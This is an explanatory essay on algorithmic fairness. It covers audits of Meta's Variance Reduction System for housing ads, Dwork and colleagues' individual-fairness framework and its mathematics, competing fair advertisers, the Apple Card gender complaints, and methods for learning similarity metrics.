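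Race is the least certain input to the calculation. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so it uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding to estimate race from surname and postcode. If the method gives someone at least a 50% probability of belonging to a group, Meta counts that person as a member. Guidehouse found that coverage changes with this cut-off but accepted 50% as standard practice.

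Meta also adds random noise to its counts by race, to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report in the series, tested the effect by having Meta process the same invented data 30 times. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its audience had not changed. Like chance in small samples, noise tends to inflate the distance, so on average it makes Meta's results look worse, and it also makes the figure for a single ad very unreliable.

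Imana and colleagues add that the reviewer gets no information on costs and runs no test ads. They also write that Meta has not told the reviewer how strong the noise is, although Guidehouse reports that Meta's compliance agreement with the Justice Department defines the noise parameters.

### Running the same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta. Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing, so they ran pairs of identical ads and labelled only one ad in each pair. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules.

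The researchers built audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Because Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred race from the location of each impression. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions. The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences so they would not bid against each other. The researchers tested six ads for both race and sex on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs.

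VRS clearly reduced racial variance, which was above 10% in all 18 tests without it but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of those. There was less variance to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 ads without VRS were already below 5%.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it as the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This is somewhat circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But Meta's estimates of how many people on each list had accounts gave almost the same shares, 43% and 45%, so the main result is probably sound.

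VRS also reduced an ad's reach, the number of different people who saw it, by an average of 9.8%. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because with a fixed budget, a 9.8% drop in reach makes each person reached cost about 11% more. Meta collects the same $20 either way, so it is the advertiser and the people who miss the ad who are worse off.

Meta later extended VRS voluntarily to employment and credit ads, and there the researchers found much less effect. They ran the hair-product ad on three audiences under each label:

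| Label | Black share of impressions | Distance from the estimated 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

The gap between housing and the other two labels is large, though one ad is not much evidence. The settlement's targets apply only to housing, and Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta publish its targets for the other categories.

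### Counting impressions instead of people

Imana and colleagues' first objection to the settlement is that it calculates variance from impressions. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, men and women each account for half of the impressions. If the baseline is also evenly split, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend using reach, the number of different people who see the ad, in the same formula.

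The baseline has a similar problem. Suppose an ad's eligible audience has 50 men and 50 women, but over the past month Meta showed the men 40 ads each and the women 60. The baseline is then 40% men and 60% women, so an ad that goes to women 60% of the time has a variance of zero. There is an argument for this baseline, because people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any ad, but it also includes any difference caused by Meta's own past decisions. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on the audit, recommends goals that do not depend on earlier ad delivery. It also points out that VRS doesn't cover disability, national origin or combinations of race and sex, which allows fairness gerrymandering.

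### Small and large ads count equally

An ad with a million impressions counts no more towards coverage than one with a few thousand. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest ones uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race allows 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19% in the sample, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The 39% of ads allowed to exceed the 5% limit could account for 90.3%.

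There is no evidence that Meta does this. The calculation also assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, which the researchers support with Meta's published data on advertisers. Their own experiment can't settle the matter, because all their test ads were small. But Guidehouse could check fairly easily, since Meta gives it every ad's impression count. Imana and colleagues recommend that Guidehouse compare the ads that meet the limits with those that don't, and that future settlements set separate targets for small and large campaigns.

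### Levelling down

Variance depends only on each group's share of impressions, so Meta can also reduce it by showing an ad less. Suppose the baseline is half men and half women, and an ad has 400 impressions among men and 600 among women, a variance of 10%. If Meta withholds 200 of the women's impressions, variance falls to zero, but no more men have seen the ad. Making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone, is called levelling down.

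In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods level down because they only measure gaps between groups. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer can close the gap by making the program miss more cancers in the first group, and this counts as progress if only the gap is measured. They argue that developers who level down owe people a justification and rarely offer one. They propose "levelling up" instead, in which the developer sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group and improves results for any group below it.

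One reply is that equality is only one value among several. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that an equal outcome can be better in one respect, even if it benefits nobody, and still be worse overall. His argument supports equality as an ideal, but it gives a regulator little reason to accept fewer detected cancers.

A stronger reply is that people compete for housing. If a landlord has one flat and fewer women see the ad, the men who see it have a better chance of getting the flat. Showing the ad to fewer women therefore benefits men, so it isn't levelling down in the strict sense. The argument is much weaker for mortgages and home insurance, which the settlement also covers, because a lender or insurer can usually serve every qualified applicant.

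American law doesn't rule out levelling down either, so a remedy can be lawful without helping anyone. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Supreme Court found that citizenship law unfairly favoured the children of unmarried American mothers over those of unmarried American fathers, and it ended the advantage instead of extending it. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court had ordered the city to desegregate them.

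Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in six pairs of the hair-product ad, three for race and three for sex. In four of them, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. (They later corrected an error in the figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions.) In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. This shows that levelling down can happen under VRS, although six tests of a single ad can't establish how often. The researchers suggest requiring that an ad with VRS get at least as many impressions as it would without it. Meta would then bear some of the cost, because each extra impression for a housing ad takes up space it could have sold to another advertiser.

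### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons using the same six ads, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

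This is good evidence that a remedy could cost advertisers less than VRS does. It does not establish that splitting campaigns would satisfy the settlement, because the researchers give no variance figures for the split campaigns, and equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions. If one group costs twice as much to reach as another, it will get half as many impressions for the same money.

Housing advertisers couldn't use the method themselves because Meta's rules prevent them from targeting people by sex or by characteristics related to race. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta apply it for them, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. Spending separately on each race uses race more directly than adjusting bids without knowing a user's race, and could face the same kind of legal objection as adjusting test scores by group. The researchers present the method as proof that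 better options exist, not as a finished replacement.

### Meta's position and the end of the settlement

Meta's defence is that it had to act before anyone agreed on the right standard. Mashayekhi et al. (2023), in the company's technical paper on VRS, note that even experts have struggled to say what fairness should mean in particular contexts. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company could not wait for consensus, especially on housing, employment and credit, where past discrimination still affects people's opportunities. He presented the privacy protections as part of the design. He also reported in October 2023 that Meta had extended VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States and would soon extend it to housing and employment ads in Canada.

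This is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect measure, but it doesn't answer the specific objections. Meta could address several of them without a new theory of fairness by publishing variance by reach, coverage by campaign size, and the effect of VRS on cost.

The settlement's term ran until 27 June 2026, and neither side appears to have announced an extension, so under its terms Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to review. An extension would also have been inconsistent with the federal government's retreat from disparate impact. Public reporting had already become less frequent before the term ended. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest from October 2024, although Meta had to report every four months until the end of the term.

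The limits on targeting initially outlasted the settlement. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, as updated in May 2026, American housing advertisers must include all sexes and, in general, all ages from 18 up. They can't select postcodes or use audiences modelled on their existing customers, and they must include the area within at least 15 miles of any place they choose. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found that Meta still required advertisers to declare housing ads and use restricted targeting on 9 July, twelve days after the settlement's term ended.

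The targeting limits can't replace VRS, because they don't affect which eligible users Meta shows an ad to. It is not publicly known whether VRS was still running in late 2026, but an outsider could find out by repeating the paired-ad test. If the housing label no longer changed the racial make-up of the audience, Meta had probably switched VRS off or weakened it.

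## "Fairness through awareness": treating similar people similarly

Under the settlement's formula, a housing ad could have a variance of zero even if all the men who saw it were well-off and none of the women who saw it could afford the rent. Dwork and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2011, also about online advertising, and proposed comparing pairs of people instead of groups.

### The ad network

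*Fairness Through Awareness* takes its example from *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*, an August 2010 article in The Wall Street Journal. The article reported that the American bank Capital One used a tracking company, x+1, to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. From a single click, x+1 correctly identified one woman as a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. The company sorted people into 66 market segments with names such as "White Picket Fences".

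Dwork and colleagues saw a risk of steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers. According to Fox News, Capital One replied that visitors could still apply for any card they wanted, though this doesn't help a visitor who never looks past the first offer.

In the proposed remedy, the ad network holds the data and assigns people to categories. Dwork and colleagues assume the network is trustworthy. The bank only specifies how much it would lose from each possible assignment. The network then looks for the set of assignments that minimizes the bank's loss while treating similar people similarly, according to a public similarity metric that a regulator might set.

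If two people's chances of landing in any given set of categories differ by at most 10 percentage points, their chances of seeing any particular card also differ by at most 10 points, however the bank then matches cards to categories.

### Why the decisions are random

For a yes/no decision, the inequality that defines individual fairness becomes

$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y,$$

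where $p(x)$ is person $x$'s chance of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It means that the chance of a yes can't change faster than the people do.

If the scores of the same eight applicants (men with 48, 49, 51 and 52, women with 20, 30, 70 and 80) are a true measure of merit, the distance between two people can be the difference in their scores divided by 100. A threshold of 50 breaks the condition, because the men with 49 and 51 are only 0.02 apart but their chances of selection are 0 and 1. No two applicants are more than 0.6 apart, so the only non-random rules that satisfy the condition are to select everybody or nobody. An employer that wants to distinguish between them must use probabilities, for example by giving each person a chance equal to their score divided by 100.

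Randomness has its own drawbacks. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that the same person may get different results on different attempts, so someone who keeps trying will probably be accepted eventually. Similar people also often get different results. If the employer makes a separate random draw for each applicant, the men with 49 and 51 will get different decisions about half the time.

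The simplest remedy in that paper is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 and select everyone whose chance is at least that high. The two men then get different decisions only if the number falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2% of the time. No other method preserves similar treatment better. But the number of people selected varies widely. The employer would select four of the eight on average, but has a 20% chance of selecting all of them and a 20% chance of selecting nobody. The paper also gives a compromise that keeps the total steadier but treats similar people a little less alike.

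Xu and Strohmer's more basic objection is that randomness blurs real differences in qualifications and, if there is enough of it, turns the decision into a lottery. The score ÷ 100 rule rejects the best applicant one time in five and accepts the worst just as often.

### The linear program

Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues choose the one that costs the decision-maker least:

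$$\min_{\mu}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{a \in A} \mu_x(a)\,L(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\mu_x,\mu_y) \le d(x,y) \ \text{ for all } x,y \in V.$$

$V$ is the set of people and $A$ the set of outcomes. The rule gives person $x$ outcome $a$ with probability $\mu_x(a)$, and $L(x,a)$ is the decision-maker's loss from giving $x$ that outcome. $D$ is a distance between two people's outcome probabilities, such as total variation. This is a linear program, which means the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently.

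Suppose the employer's gain from each hire is the person's score minus 50, so it gains 30 by hiring the woman with 80 and loses 30 by hiring the woman with 20. Without a fairness condition, the employer would hire the four people above 50 and gain 1 + 2 + 20 + 30 = 53. With the condition, it does best by letting the chances rise with the scores as steeply as the metric allows. The score ÷ 100 rule does this, and its expected gain is 26.1, about half of what the employer would gain without the condition.

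The metric doesn't determine who benefits, because a lender that wants customers with good credit and one that wants customers with bad credit can both use the same metric with different losses.

Total variation is a poor choice of $D$ for rare outcomes. If two people are 0.02 apart, one may see an ad three times as often as the other, 3% of the time rather than 1%. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative under which no outcome can be more than $e^{d(x,y)}$ times as likely for one person as for the other. At a distance of 0.02, if one person's chance is 1%, the other's can be at most 1.02%. They took this idea from differential privacy, which Dwork helped invent to protect people whose records are in a database. It requires the answers to a query to have almost the same probabilities whether or not the database includes any one person.

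The program becomes unwieldy for large populations, because a million people form about 500 billion pairs. According to *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), several later methods enforce the condition only among close neighbours. Dwork and colleagues offer a faster method that treats each person as it would a randomly chosen person, who is usually similar. They also prove that, in the worst case, the loss under the ratio version grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions in which people differ, so requiring similar treatment can greatly increase the loss when the metric takes many characteristics into account.

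### Three unfair systems with equal selection rates

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of systems that satisfy demographic parity but treat individuals unfairly. They call the first "reduced utility". Suppose there are 900 students from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and half of each group is talented. In the majority, the talented students go into finance and the others into engineering. In the minority, it is the other way round. A company that recruits every finance student takes 50% of each group, including all the talented majority students but none of the talented minority students.

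The company's rule is wrong about every minority student but 90% accurate overall, because the minority is small. Dwork made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016). The company's mistake is ignoring group membership, which explains the "awareness" in the paper's title. A good metric would treat an engineer from the minority as similar to a finance student from the majority.

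In the "self-fulfilling prophecy," a firm deliberately chooses unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their poor performance. Careless hiring from one group, as in Fairlearn's example, can do similar damage. Dwork and colleagues mention a variant in which auditors count a firm's interviews with minority candidates, and the firm invites enough of them but makes little effort to find the best.

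Shareholders of the American bank Wells Fargo alleged something similar. The bank had a policy of considering diverse candidates for certain jobs, and the shareholders claimed that managers held interviews for jobs that were already filled, or with people who weren't qualified. Wells Fargo agreed to pay $85 million, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to HR Dive. The bank said the claims had no merit, Muccigrosso reported in *Wells Fargo moves to settle DEI lawsuit*. The case was about whether the bank had misled investors, so the settlement didn't establish how it treated applicants. But if the allegations were true, an audit of interview rates could have made the bank look better than it was.

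In "subset targeting", a system satisfies parity for a group but not for part of it. Suppose one in five HIV-positive people has AIDS. An ad network puts everyone with AIDS into one category, along with a random fifth of HIV-negative people. That category contains 20% of each group. A company that refuses to deal with anyone in it would exclude everyone with AIDS and keep four fifths of its HIV-negative customers. Kearns and colleagues later studied this problem under the name "fairness gerrymandering".

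Individual fairness rules out all three practices if the metric is right. For example, if AIDS is irrelevant to the service, a person with AIDS is at distance 0 from otherwise similar people without HIV, so both must have the same chance of being placed in the category.

The Lipschitz condition also prevents what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism. A bank might reject one excellent white applicant so that it can cite the case whenever a rejected Black applicant complains of discrimination. Under the condition, the bank could do this only by also lowering the chances of everyone similar to that white applicant.

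All of this requires a metric for how similar two people are. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) says few organisations have adopted individual fairness because such a metric is hard to find.

### The largest gap individual fairness allows

Treating similar people similarly doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, but it does limit the gap. Dwork and colleagues proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap that any individually fair rule can produce between groups $S$ and $T$ is

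$$\max_{p}\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{x \in S}\, p(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in T}\, p(y)\Big) = W_d(S,T).$$

$W_d(S,T)$ is the earth mover's distance between the two groups, with $d(x,y)$ as the distance between person $x$ and person $y$. Earlier uses of earth mover's distance compared the scores a system had given. Here it compares the people themselves, so a regulator with a metric and a sample of people could calculate the limit before anyone builds a system. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the same limit applies to the total variation distance between the groups' outcomes.

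For the eight applicants, the earth mover's distance is 23.5 points, or 0.235 after dividing by 100. No individually fair rule can therefore produce a gap of more than 23.5 percentage points. The actual gap depends on the rule:

| Chance of selection | Men's rate | Women's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score ÷ 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Distance from 50, ÷ 100 | 1.5% | 25% | 23.5 points |
| Points above 50, ÷ 100 (otherwise 0) | 0.75% | 12.5% | 11.75 points |

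All three rules are individually fair, because none of them lets the chance change by more than one percentage point per point of score. The first produces no gap because both groups have the same average score. The second reaches the limit by favouring people at both extremes. An employer is unlikely to want that, but a tutoring company with courses for struggling and advanced students might. The third produces a gap of 11.75 points, the largest possible if higher scorers must always have at least as good a chance as lower scorers.

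A limit on the gap doesn't limit the impact ratio. Under both the second and third rules, men are selected at 0.06 times the women's rate, far below four fifths. The version of the Lipschitz condition that limits ratios would prevent a ratio this low. Because the men and women can be paired so that nobody is more than 0.28 from their partner, the men's rate would have to be at least $e^{-0.28}$, or 0.76, times the women's.

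*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) applies similar reasoning to accuracy. If the distributions of two groups are close, a Lipschitz condition also helps keep a model's accuracy similar for both.

### Why the limit is exact

If we pair the men and women by rank, as in the original calculation of the earth mover's distance, the two chances within each pair can differ by at most the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups is the average of these differences, so it can't exceed the average distance, 0.235. Any pairing gives a valid limit, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest one.

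Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to prove that some rule always reaches the limit. Finding the individually fair rule with the largest gap is a linear program in which each constraint requires that person $x$'s chance exceed person $y$'s by at most $d(x,y)$. Multiplying each constraint by a suitable weight and adding the results gives an upper limit on the gap. These weights describe a transport plan, in which the weight on a pair is the amount of earth moved between those two people. The upper limit is the amount moved times the distance, summed over all pairs. By a standard theorem, the lowest limit obtainable in this way equals the largest gap that a rule can produce.

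This argument allows chances greater than 1. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's chance doesn't change the gap, so one can lower them all until the smallest is 0. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest is then at most 1. If distances can exceed 1, the limit still holds but may be useless. For example, if the distance were one tenth of the score difference, the limit for the eight applicants would be 2.35, although no gap in selection rates can exceed 1.

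*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives a general version of this link between transport costs and Lipschitz functions, and associates it with work by Kantorovich and Rubinstein from 1958. Dwork and colleagues used this existing mathematics to determine when fairness to individuals also produces parity between groups.

### When the groups are far apart

If the groups are very different under the metric, the theorem allows a very large gap. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a minority makes up 10% of the people and mostly has low credit scores. With 1,000 people, the numbers are:

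| | Low credit score | High credit score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Majority | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose the metric puts people in the same column at distance 0 and people in different columns at distance 1. A bank advertises a good loan to everyone with a high score and a worse one to everyone else. This policy is individually fair, but 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority see the better offer. This 80-percentage-point gap is the largest the theorem allows, because 80% of the minority would have to change columns to match the majority.

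A hostile bank could go further and replace the worse offer with an insulting message designed to drive people away. It would lose 90% of its potential minority customers but only 10% of its potential majority customers, and it would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The only protection for the minority is that the bank must also insult 90 people from the majority.

Adding demographic parity as a further constraint doesn't solve the problem. Let $a$ be the chance that someone with a low score sees the better loan, and $b$ the chance for someone with a high score. The rates for the minority and the majority are then

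$$0.9a + 0.1b \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1a + 0.9b,$$

which are equal only if $a = b$. The bank would have to ignore credit scores completely.

Whether the original gap is unfair depends on what the credit scores measure. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) warn that individual fairness alone can perpetuate inequality if the metric reflects past discrimination.

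### Fair affirmative action

For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires demographic parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment between groups. The network

1. assigns each member of the minority a counterpart in the majority, or a random mix of counterparts, so that the assignments cover the whole majority evenly and the total distance is as small as possible,
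2. solves the linear program for the majority alone, but includes the bank's losses on the minority members assigned to each person, and
3. gives each member of the minority the same treatment as their counterpart.

Similar members of the minority must also get similar mixes of counterparts in the first step.

In the loan example, the 10 minority members with high scores get counterparts with high scores. Each of the other 90 has an eight-in-nine chance of getting a counterpart with a high score and a one-in-nine chance of getting one with a low score. If the bank still offers the better loan to majority members with high scores, 90% of each group sees it. But a minority member with a low score now has an 89% chance of seeing the better loan, while a majority member with the same score has no chance.

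Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on this unequal treatment. They measure it for each minority member as the largest amount by which the difference between that person's treatment and any majority member's exceeds what the metric allows. The average of these excesses can't be greater than the average distance between minority members and their counterparts. In the loan example, the excess is 8/9 for 90% of the minority and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.8, exactly the limit. The procedure removes an 80-point gap between the groups by creating differences that are, on average, equally large between people with the same credit score.

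The bank also bears a cost. The better loan now reaches 820 people with high scores and, on average, 80 with low scores. If the bank loses more than about ten times as much on each low-score customer as it earns on each high-score customer, it does best by withdrawing the better loan from everyone. Dwork and colleagues allow a variant that leaves out the losses on the minority, so the bank doesn't influence how the network treats them.

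This is still better than imposing parity alone. The bank can't fill its quota with the least qualified members of the minority, because the network selects their counterparts by similarity and must treat similar minority members alike. The procedure has so far been worked out only for groups that don't overlap. Dwork and colleagues left overlapping groups, such as women and Black applicants, as an open problem. Many later methods handle the conflict more loosely. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe training objectives that penalize both gaps between groups and different treatment of similar people, and the developer decides how much weight to give each penalty.

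Another option is to change the metric so that the strongest members of each group count as similar to one another. The argument is that test scores may not reflect the potential of people who had fewer opportunities. The result is close to repairing scores by rank. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that, for college admissions, her approach would resemble the Texas rule that guarantees the top students from each high school a place at a state university. Because many schools are segregated, the rule admits top performers from each racial group. It also depends on a student's school rather than their race, which probably makes it easier to defend in court than adjusting scores by race.

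She also mentioned a proposal by John Roemer, an expert on distributive justice at Yale, to group students by their mothers' education and choose those in each group who spend the most time on homework. Roemer would not compare all students directly because someone from a family with little education may never have seen anybody study for long hours, and so may not realise it is possible.

### Fair advertisers in competition

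Even with a perfect metric, several individually fair systems can be unfair when combined. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied advertisers competing for a single space on a page. Suppose a woman and a man are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids half the time to show each of them its ad. A shop that sells household goods bids for the woman 80% of the time and for the man 20% of the time, which is fair under its own metric because she is much more likely to buy. The shop always outbids the employer, so the woman sees the job ad less often than the man.

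The woman sees the job ad only when the shop doesn't bid and the employer does, which happens 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. The man sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. An auditor who tested either advertiser separately would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with almost any two tasks, whatever method the platform uses to choose between competing ads. This kind of competition can also skew who sees an ad on Facebook.

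They propose that the platform first pick an advertiser at random and then consider only that advertiser's bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, the woman and the man both see the job ad 25% of the time. The drawback is that the ad space is empty more often. The woman's chance of seeing any ad falls from 90% to 65%, and the man's from 60% to 35%.

*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) reports that when advertisers from different categories compete, no method can guarantee both fairness in every category and good results for users overall. In some examples, the fair allocation is worse for every user than an unfair one. The paper instead proposes letting users choose a few categories of ads that matter to them and requiring similar treatment within each category.

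## The Apple Card complaints: deciding who counts as similar

A bank and its customers can agree that similar people deserve similar treatment and still disagree about who is similar. This happened in November 2019 with the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and Goldman Sachs had launched three months earlier. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much each customer could borrow.

On 7 November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that the card's "black box algorithm" had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. Telford (2019) reported in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* that the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses jointly own what they acquire during marriage. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's. According to Good Morning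 America, he added that they had "no separate bank accounts or credit cards or assets of any kind".

David's wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, then published her own statement, *About the Apple Card* (2019). She wrote that she had no debts, had never paid late, and had a higher credit score and a far longer US credit history than her husband. Customer service told her "It's just the algorithm", then raised her limit to match his without a real explanation.

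Goldman Sachs replied that it assessed every application independently, based on the applicant's own income, credit scores, debts and record of managing them. Two members of a family could therefore get very different decisions. Its statement, which appears in MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019), also denied that the bank ever used gender.

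### What the regulator found

New York State's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, announced an investigation within days and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. They used regression analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between men's and women's results remains after accounting for other recorded differences.

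The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through disparate impact. But it did not publish the regression's coefficients, its list of variables or the average credit limits for men and women, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was before or after the adjustment.

Spouses who complained typically had different credit scores, and their credit files differed in other ways. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The department said that lenders may prefer a long record of varied borrowing to one or two cards, even if the customer always pays those cards off in full. That could explain why someone with no debts and a perfect payment record got a low limit, although the department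 did not publish details of any couple's file.

It did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. American law requires lenders to explain a refusal, but not the size of a credit limit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later found that Apple and Goldman Sachs had broken consumer protection and lending laws, according to Michigan Public (2024). That case concerned poor customer service and misleading marketing of interest-free financing, not discrimination.

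The regression addresses only part of the couples' complaint. Suppose a bank offers $2,000 of credit for each account an applicant already holds in their own name. If husbands average six accounts and wives three, their average limits are $12,000 and $6,000. A regression that adjusts for the number of accounts shows no gap, because husbands and wives with the same number get the same limit. This clears the bank only if the number of accounts is a fair reason to lend more.

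The law lets lenders use credit history, so the department's legal conclusion is reasonable. But the department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. Treating men and women with equal credit files the same way could also underrate women. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution told Telford that women are better credit risks than men after controlling for income and other factors.

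### The same spouses under two metrics

Ben and Anna are an invented married couple who share all their money. The bank's highest limit is $20,000.

| | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Accounts in own name | 8 | 1 |
| Credit limit | $15,000 | $3,000 |

The limits differ by $12,000, or 0.6 of the maximum. Individual fairness allows this only if the similarity metric puts the spouses at least 0.6 apart. The complainants' metric might compare household incomes, while a simplified version of the bank's might compare accounts:

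$$d_{\text{household}} = \frac{|200{,}000 - 200{,}000|}{200{,}000} = 0, \qquad d_{\text{file}} = \frac{|8 - 1|}{10} = 0.7.$$

The same two limits are therefore unfair under the household metric and fair under the file metric.

Giving both spouses $15,000 would satisfy both metrics, because individual fairness never requires a bank to treat people differently. But another customer, Carla, is single, earns $40,000 and has one card. She is at distance 0 from Anna under the file metric, and Anna is at distance 0 from Ben under the household metric. To satisfy both metrics, the bank would have to give all three the same limit. With enough customers like these, it could hardly distinguish between anyone, so someone has to choose between the metrics.

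*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that individual unfairness, unlike group unfairness, can be proved with a small, fixed number of people. When individual fairness is defined by a similarity metric, two people are enough. Heinemeier Hansson's complaint compared two people, but one couple can't show that a bank discriminates against women in general. The regulator's finding about women in general also doesn't establish that spouses with shared finances should get different limits.

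Ben-David and colleagues also object that the original definition shows when two people's treatment differs too much, but not which of them the bank has wronged. Goldman Sachs raised the two wives' limits, but lowering their husbands' limits would have closed the gap just as well.

### Asking people who is similar

A regulator could try to get a metric from human judges. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well. Few people could say that two applicants are 0.37 apart, but many could say whether applicant A is more like B or more like C. The procedure therefore relies mostly on comparisons:

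1. Pick one applicant $r$ as a reference point.
2. Use comparisons to rank everyone else by their distance from $r$.
3. Ask for numerical distances at the two ends of the ranking. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat the step for each half.
4. Estimate the distance between any two applicants $x$ and $y$ as the difference between their distances from $r$.

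The last step works because distances obey the triangle inequality, which implies

$$|d(r,x) - d(r,y)| \le d(x,y).$$

Apart from a small rounding error, the estimate is never too large. An estimate that is too small is safe, because it only makes the fairness condition stricter. Ranking 1,000 applicants takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, whereas measuring every pair directly would take 499,500 numerical answers. At ten seconds per comparison, the arbiter would still need about 28 hours.

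The estimates can be much too strict. Take the eight applicants from earlier sections and suppose the true metric is the difference in their scores divided by 100. If the reference point is the man who scored 51, the woman who scored 30 is 0.21 away from him and the woman who scored 70 is 0.19 away. The procedure puts these two women only 0.02 apart instead of 0.40, so an employer would have to give them almost the same chance. Ilvento solves this by using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate for each pair. Adding the woman who scored 20 as a reference point gives the correct 0.40.

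The main results assume a single, consistent arbiter who never changes their mind, or several who always agree. A looser version allows imprecise numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Neither version would settle the Apple Card dispute, because one fair-minded arbiter could look at household wealth and another at credit files.

### Learning a metric from examples

Software can also infer a metric from examples of people whom someone considers comparable. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, describe each person by a list of numbers $\varphi$ and define the distance as

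$$d(x_1,x_2) = (\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (\varphi_1 - \varphi_2),$$

where $\Sigma$ is a table of weights that sets how much each kind of difference counts.

Their method FACE starts with groups of comparable examples. It finds the combinations of characteristics that vary most within the groups and gives them a weight of zero. Their method EXPLORE starts with pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a judge calls a pair at distance $d$ comparable with probability $2/(1+e^{d})$, which is 100% at distance 0 and 24% at distance 2, and picks the weights that best fit the labels. FACE works better when the groups contain few errors, while EXPLORE works better with inconsistent labels.

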